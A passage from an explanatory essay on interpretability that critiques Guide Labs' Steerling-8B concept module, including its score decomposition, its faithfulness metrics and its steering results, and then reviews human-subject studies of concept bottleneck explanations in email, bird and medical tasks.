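- The labelled concept "investing" has a score of 0.5 and the list (1.6, 0.4), so it adds 0.5 × (3.2 + 0.4) = 1.8. Another labelled concept, "risk", has a score of 0.8 and the list (0.5, 0), so it adds 0.8. Together the labelled concepts add 2.6.
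- The unlabelled concepts sum to (1.5, 0.4), which adds 3.4.
- The remainder is (0.3, 0.4), which adds 1.0.

The three contributions add up to exactly 7. If a user switches off "investing" and holds everything else fixed, the score falls by exactly 1.8, to 5.2.

### Four training losses

Guide Labs trains the network and the concept module together to reduce four losses:

- The language loss measures how well the model predicts hidden tokens.
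- The concept loss compares the labelled concepts' scores with the annotator's labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to reproduce whatever part of $h$ the true labelled concepts leave out.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the labelled part and the unlabelled part.

The annotator labels chunks of text, not single tokens, so the concept loss uses the probability that a concept appears at least once in the chunk:

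$$1 - \prod_{t} (1 - k_{c,t})$$

If a concept scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on three tokens, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.93. A hundred tokens that each score 0.02 give 0.87. The loss can therefore be low even if the concept responds to the wrong words in the passage, or weakly to all of them.

Early in training, the model often receives the true labelled concepts instead of its own predictions, which resembles the independent training of Koh and colleagues. Guide Labs does this because the language loss could otherwise push extra information into the concept scores. By the end of training, the model uses only its own predictions, so the language loss can again encourage this leakage.

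### Why the sum is always exact

The division of each token's score is exact, as Guide Labs stresses, because the remainder is defined as $h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. The parts would therefore add up to $h$ even if every concept had the wrong name. In the example, if the model had given "investing" a score of 0 instead of 0.5, the labelled concepts would add 1.8 less, the remainder would add 1.8 more, and "stock" would still score 7.

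When nobody intervenes, the finished model's output layer therefore receives the same $h$ as it would in an ordinary language model, and removing the concept module would not change the text. This means the module isn't a strict bottleneck, although training does encourage the model to put useful information into the concepts, partly by randomly switching off some of the remainder.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier, stricter design in which only labelled and unlabelled concepts reached the output. Guide Labs later compared smaller models trained with and without the remainder, and kept it because models trained without it lost too much capability. According to its release post, removing the remainder from the finished Steerling-8B has only a small effect on several benchmarks. Only the comparison of smaller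 models tests whether a model can learn to do without the remainder.

### How much runs through the labelled concepts?

Guide Labs reports that its concept module accounts for 87.6 per cent of token scores. It calculates this figure by comparing the sizes of the three contributions, ignoring their signs:

$$\frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

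The measure counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together. In the example it is (2.6 + 3.4)/7, or 86 per cent, although the labelled concepts supply only 37 per cent. It would also be 86 per cent if the labelled concepts supplied almost nothing and the unlabelled ones supplied 6. The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to capture whatever the labels miss, so the figure can rise because the unlabelled concepts have improved.

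The measure also ignores the signs of the contributions, so it can understate how much the remainder matters. If the labelled concepts add 10, the unlabelled ones subtract 9 and the remainder adds 1, the measure is 95 per cent, yet the remainder supplies half of the total score of 2.

Even a correct division of one token's score doesn't explain why the model preferred that token to another. Suppose the closest rival to "stock" is "bond", with weights (2.1, 0.4):

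| Part | "stock" | "bond" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled concepts | 2.60 | 2.60 | 0.00 |
| Unlabelled concepts | 3.40 | 3.31 | 0.09 |
| Remainder | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Total | 7.00 | 6.70 | 0.30 |

"Investing" and "risk" make both "stock" and "bond" likely but don't help to choose between them. The remainder supplies a seventh of the score for "stock" but 70 per cent of its lead over "bond". Real cases may be less extreme, but I expect labelled concepts to explain the topic of a passage better than its exact wording. In an answer about savings, the choice between "stock" and "bond" matters.

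The unlabelled concepts may still be meaningful. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken text encoding. But people named these concepts after training, so the names need the same checks as names produced by the discover-then-name method.

### Does a labelled concept mean its name?

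Guide Labs calls an explanation causally faithful if it correctly predicts the effect of changing a concept's value, and semantically faithful if the concept's description also matches what the value represents. In its example, a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender. The explanation would still correctly predict the effect of switching the concept off, but a reader would not know that gender had influenced the output.

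Guide Labs offers two main results on whether its concepts match their names. First, the labelled concepts detect their labels in new text with an AUC of 0.962. Like concept accuracy, this doesn't measure what other information a concept's score contains. Second, Guide Labs listed the tokens that each concept promotes most and asked a language model to rate how well they fitted the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. This is reasonable evidence about a concept's effect on the output, but an average can hide many badly named concepts, and the test doesn't examine what in the text activates a concept.

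The independence loss doesn't stop "sports" from carrying information that belongs to another labelled concept, because it compares the labelled part as a whole with the unlabelled part. Like concept whitening, it also targets only correlation.

Guide Labs also claims that its models become easier to interpret as they grow, because all four of its measures improved with more computing power. Training directly reduces two of these measures, which are losses, and the reconstruction loss tends to raise a third, the share that comes from concepts. During the main training run of Steerling-8B, that share rose from 62 to 85 per cent. The match between names and tokens peaked near 4 in the first third of the run and ended at 3.73, so a larger share from concepts doesn't imply better names.

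All these figures come from Guide Labs, and nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of them. Guide Labs has released the model's weights, so others could check them.

### A forum critic and the steering results

Soon after the release, the LessWrong user simulus argued in *simulus shortform* that training a model with a loss that aligns its internal activity with labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. Simulus called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", the forum's term for training a model on the output of the tool meant to inspect it.

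Each concept's contribution is a real term in the token's score, and removing it while holding the rest fixed changes that score. The objection is therefore too strong if taken literally. A weaker version is sound, because the concept loss rewards agreement with labels whether or not the labelled concepts contribute much to the score.

The company's steering experiments come closest to answering this question. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) steered Steerling-8B towards each of 100 concepts on 20 prompts. A language model then judged how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well it read. The average concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371.

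The June report uses a similar test with 72 concepts and scores from 0 to 2, and adds a comparison with describing the concept in the prompt. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is low if either is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
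| After main training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main training, prompting had the better combined score. Steering at any strength also failed for about a third of the concepts, whose scores stayed near zero even when Guide Labs added the concept's own list of numbers to the hidden state. By the company's measure, concepts already accounted for 85 per cent of token scores in that model. A model can therefore score highly on this measure even if many of its labelled concepts can't be steered.

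Guide Labs attributes the failure to the lack of steering during training, so it added steering to the training. One new loss trains the model to activate a concept when someone injects it, and another trains the model to then write words associated with that concept. In a shorter experiment that isolated this change, the concept score rose only from 1.208 to 1.244 and quality from 0.989 to 1.139, so much of the improvement in the table may come from other changes to the training.

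These results show that the concept directions can influence the text. They are weaker evidence of how the model produces unsteered text, because steering adds a direction to several layers of the network before the concept module rather than just changing a concept's score. The method for suppressing a concept also lowers the scores of all the words associated with it, whether or not the concept was active. A filter on landlord words would keep a text off the subject of landlords without showing that a "landlord" concept had produced the original text.

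### The claim that ordinary networks are already readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in the post *Neural Networks are Already Clean* that networks may not need a special concept layer. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the post at length on the blog thezvi. Many researchers had concluded that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Cammarata, who helped propose that explanation, now thinks that most such neurons have one central meaning that people had missed.

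His best-known example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats and cars. He now describes it as a detector of V shapes. In a language model, a neuron that responded to "pr" also responded to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr". He also describes how a neuron can come to detect related text, such as one that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

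He estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is presumably one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. He reports similar results for much larger models.

If he is right, an explanation could use the network's own parts and would need no concept labels. His examples also cast doubt on any list of concepts drawn up in advance. One neuron tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative, a concept few people would think to list. He suspects that a familiar concept such as "deception" is made up of smaller parts that a single label would hide.

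But an analyst who names a neuron after training can adjust the name to fit the examples. Someone who keeps looking for something that cats and cars have in common will probably find it, so "V shape" is convincing only if it predicts the neuron's response to new pictures. A name based on the neuron's strongest responses may also leave out weaker ones, which could matter in total, as with the unlabelled units in the hybrid bird model.

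Cammarata suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs, but he calls this highly speculative. Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but in some ways overstated. He warns against reading it as a jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent of neurons understood, because the two figures measure different things. He also notes that interpretability specialists were less enthusiastic than many others.

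### Measurements that would decide

For Steerling-8B, the most useful missing number is the share of each choice that comes from labelled concepts alone. If $y$ is the token the model chose and $y'$ its closest rival, that share is

$$\frac{\hat{k} \cdot (W_y - W_{y'})}{h \cdot (W_y - W_{y'})}$$

It is zero in the "stock" and "bond" example. Because contributions can cancel, researchers should report the other two parts alongside it, and give the spread over many tokens as well as the average.

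They should also test how changing each part affects the output. An interchange intervention could replace the labelled part with the labelled part from another passage, while holding the unlabelled part and the remainder fixed. Repeating this for the other two parts would show which of the three most often changes the chosen word.

Guide Labs could test its headline figure of 87.6 per cent by training a small model in the same way, but with the concept labels randomly reassigned among passages. I expect the concept module's share would stay high, because the unlabelled concepts could make up for the useless labels. If it did, the headline figure would not be evidence that the named concepts matter.

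To test a name such as "sports", people could write pairs of passages that separate sport from what usually accompanies it. One passage might report a women's chess final without team names or scores, and another might describe an election in the language of a football match. The "sports" score should depend on the subject rather than the vocabulary or the players' gender.

Researchers could test Cammarata's neurons the same way. One group would write a description of each neuron, and a second group would use only that description to predict the neuron's response to new passages chosen to be difficult. Researchers could then keep only the 100 best-described neurons or labelled concepts for a given answer, replace everything else with values from unrelated text, and count how often each model still gives that answer.

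## Do concept explanations help people judge a model?

A faithful explanation can be useless to the person who reads it, so finding out whether concept explanations help takes experiments with people. A radiologist might learn nothing from 112 accurate concept scores because the list is too long to check, or because she could already grade the knee without it. She might also accept a wrong grade because an unfaithful explanation names a familiar sign of disease.

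Users can accept a model's wrong answer or reject a right one, mistakes that *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) calls overreliance and underreliance. Overreliance is more common in experiments. Explanations don't always reduce either mistake. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) found that people tended to decide better with an AI's prediction, but found no conclusive evidence that explaining the prediction made a difference. Incorrect explanations can also mislead people. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text, and the two could reinforce each other.

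### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested concept bottleneck models in two experiments. In one, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items without feedback, and the model classified eight of the ten correctly.

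Both models used six concepts, such as "reply request" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows, with a linear label predictor. One group worked without the model, and a second saw only the model's answer. A third also saw a box for each concept, blue if the model had detected it and grey if not. A fourth could click on the boxes to change the concepts and see how the answer changed. The table shows how often people's final decisions were right.

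| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

With emails, all three groups that had the model did better than the group without it, and those three didn't differ significantly from each other. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without the model, but neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the model's answer. This is weak evidence that showing concepts helps people more than showing the answer alone.

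Concepts seemed to reduce overreliance in the email task. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for people who also saw fixed concepts. There was no such benefit in the sparrow task. The rounded averages imply that unaided people were right about roughly 70 per cent of the photographs that the model got wrong, compared with 50 to 55 per cent for people who saw the answer, with or without fixed concepts, and 60 per cent for those who could change the concepts. These differences weren't statistically significant, but each person saw only two wrong answers from the model.

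About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues left them out of the sparrow results, accuracy in that group rose to 86 per cent, significantly above the 79 per cent for people given the answer alone. This compares the more engaged members of one group with everyone in another. Bogani and colleagues doubt that engagement explains the whole gain, because leaving out people who never changed a concept brought no comparable improvement with emails. It did bring some improvement, though. The odds of a right decision rose from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of unaided people with emails, and from 1.98 to 2.69 times with sparrows.

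The instructions may also explain part of the benefit. Only the groups that saw concepts received a list of the six features and the species each one suggests. The other groups had to work from three example photographs of each species. The list would make the task easier even if the model's concept scores were useless, and no group received the list without the scores.

Some of the names on the boxes also didn't match the training labels. The "crested head" detector was trained on labels for a brown crown, and the "warm-coloured eyebrow" detector on labels for a buff nape (the back of the neck). The boxes showed only yes or no, but the label predictor used soft scores, so the model could give different answers when the boxes were identical. People can evidently do better with a model even when its explanations aren't fully faithful.

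Seeing or changing concepts didn't significantly affect overall trust in either experiment. People who changed concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the answer to agree that the system could outperform a novice. In the sparrow experiment, people who could change concepts were more confident in their decisions than unaided people, but in the email experiment confidence was about the same in every group.

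### Users who make mistakes

Koh and colleagues simulated a user who knows the true value of every concept, and most later experiments on corrections do the same. Bogani and colleagues' participants were much less reliable. With sparrows, they changed 33 per cent of the concepts the model got wrong and 5 per cent of those it got right. With emails, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent.

Even a low rate of changing correct concepts matters, because most concepts are correct to begin with. Suppose the model gets one of the six concepts wrong. Participants in the sparrow task would fix an average of 0.33 errors and introduce 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 new ones. Participants in the email task would fix 0.22 and introduce 0.45, making the concepts less accurate overall.

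The real harm may be smaller, since the instructions invited people to explore how the answer would change. Mistakes are also harder to define for emails. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts themselves and initially agreed on 90 per cent of the labels for sparrows but only 74 per cent for emails. Still, the calculation fits the results. With sparrows, people were right 88 per cent of the time when they had changed a concept and 79 per cent when they hadn't. With emails, the figures were 82 and 83 per cent.

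Real users may also make fewer corrections than a model needs. The simulated users described earlier needed about 13 corrections per bird photograph, while these participants made about one, though they had only six concepts to check. Verghese and colleagues found that stopping after a few accurate corrections can do harm.

Careful users may also be unsure whether a concept is present, for instance because a bird's tail is out of view. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) simulated users who corrected a model's concepts by entering a probability instead of a definite yes or no. With models trained on definite labels, even a little uncertainty made corrections much less useful. Training on uncertain labels restored some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in training did harm.

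Researchers still assume perfect users, though some now acknowledge this. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a paper on cancer imaging, simulates a clinician who replaces exactly the concepts that are wrong. These corrections raised diagnostic AUC by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The paper acknowledges that a real radiologist wouldn't know in advance which concepts to correct.

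### How many concepts people can use

Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts, partly because of an earlier experiment. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 online workers to mark which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts they could see in photographs of places such as bedrooms. The workers then picked which of four classes they thought a network had predicted. Another group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

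| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, a program added up the weights of the concepts each worker marked, and the last column shows how often the class with the highest total was the network's answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which the true concept labels would have given that answer, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100 per cent. Mistakes in recognising concepts lowered the workers' score by about 35 points, leaving them little better than people who had spent less time looking at examples.

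When workers could choose between explanations of different lengths, 82 per cent preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6 per cent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend no more than 32. I wouldn't treat 32 as a threshold, since recognition was worse with 16 concepts than with 8, and the recognition task never used more than 32. But the 112 concepts in the standard bird model are too many for most people to check. A builder can show only the most important ones, but the explanation then leaves out whatever the others contributed.

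### One network, two explanations

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that an explanation can depend heavily on the labelled images used to produce it. They explained the same scene-recognition network twice, once with concept labels from the ADE20k dataset and once with labels from Pascal. The main concepts for "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

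The researchers also labelled 123 individual neurons, and 60 of them received very different names from the two datasets. One was a "pool table" neuron according to the first dataset and a "horse" neuron according to the second. The researchers then compared the two datasets' concept activation vectors for 32 concepts. The average similarity was below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, although the vectors detected their concepts reasonably well. One possible reason is that the datasets contain different things. For example, dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's.

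These explanations were all added after training. An ordinary concept bottleneck model's concepts are fixed during training, so switching datasets afterward cannot alone change its explanation. A post-hoc bottleneck is more vulnerable to such a switch because it takes its concept directions from datasets like these.

A user who saw only one explanation, such as "bathroom, because there is a toilet", might have no reason to doubt it. But Ramaswamy and colleagues found that toilets were harder for a network to detect than bathrooms, so the network may have recognised the room without first detecting the toilet.

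### Studies with doctors

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin photographs. A bottleneck model with 22 concepts gave a second opinion, and the doctors could change its concept scores with sliders. The model diagnosed 70 per cent of the photographs correctly, and the doctors 78 per cent. Nobody worked without the model, as Bogani and colleagues point out, so we can't tell whether it helped.

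Seven of the twelve doctors changed at least one concept score. Their changes often made the scores more accurate but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighed the concepts differently from the doctors.

The doctors agreed with the model's original answer on 82 per cent of the photographs where they left the concepts alone and 66 per cent of those where they changed any. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing concepts protects people from trusting a model too much. But a doctor who already doubts an answer is more likely to change the concepts, which would produce the same pattern.

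In the same paper, 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the model's concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, raised the share of correct moves from 84.6 to 91.0 per cent when the model was accurate and from 78.1 to 81.4 per cent when it was less accurate. Being able to change the concepts did not raise it significantly further, but each group had only 13 people.

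Larger studies have tested a related kind of explanation, in which an AI system justifies its diagnosis of a melanoma or a harmless mole in terms that dermatologists use. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports that dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it gave explanations. In a study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, accuracy also rose with explanations, from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent. But 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations, while 34 did better and 22 did the same.

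A review of medical imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found six that tested concept-based explanations on clinicians. In the largest, with 46 participants across six hospitals, clinicians judged the explanations useful in 75 per cent of cases. In another, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with interactive concepts. The review calls these results promising, but the samples are small, and ratings of usefulness don't measure faithfulness.

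### Varying the faithfulness of the explanation

Bogani et al., Furby et al. and Ramaswamy et al. measured accuracy, agreement with the model, trust or preference, but none of them compared faithful explanations with unfaithful ones.

An exploratory analysis by Bogani and colleagues comes closest to addressing this question. For sparrows that the model classified correctly, they counted the errors among the displayed concepts. Each additional error seemed to make people less likely to accept the right answer when the concepts were fixed, but not when people could change them. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was. The analysis concerns the accuracy of the concepts rather than the faithfulness of the explanation.

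*ReCAP* (2026) presents a method for gathering medical findings one at a time and concludes that a correct diagnosis doesn't imply a reliable explanation. It leaves testing with clinicians to future work.

Researchers could isolate the effect of faithfulness by showing people two explanations of the same model. Suppose the model adds up contributions from the named concepts and from a side channel that responds to a clinic's metal marker. One knee has a small bone spur and a marker. Its true grade is 1, but the model gives it a 3. The faithful explanation would be "bone spur 0.4, metal marker 2.6", and the unfaithful one would swap the numbers. Both have the same length and total, and both correctly report a spur and a marker, so any difference in people's decisions should come from how the explanation divides the grade between the two.

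The study would need five groups. One would see only the model's answer, two would see the faithful display, and two would see the unfaithful one. One group in each pair would also be able to change the concepts. Switching off the spur would lower the grade by 0.4 with either display, which should surprise anyone who had read that the spur contributed 2.6. Every group would receive the same list of signs and their meanings, so that no group learned more about knees than another.

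Each person would judge about 40 x-rays, with the model wrong on at least ten. The marker should be as common on mild knees as on severe ones, so that nobody could do well just by rejecting every answer that came with a marker. The researchers would report how often people rejected wrong answers and how often they accepted right ones. Bogani and colleagues calculated that they needed 85 people in each group to detect a small effect, so five groups would need 425. Few researchers could recruit that many radiologists, so the study might start with lay people and simpler pictures, then repeat the most informative comparisons with doctors.

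Finally, participants would predict the model's grade for new knees, some with a spur but no marker and others with a marker but no spur. People who believed the unfaithful display would expect the model to give higher grades to the knees with a spur, although it is the marker that raises the grade.
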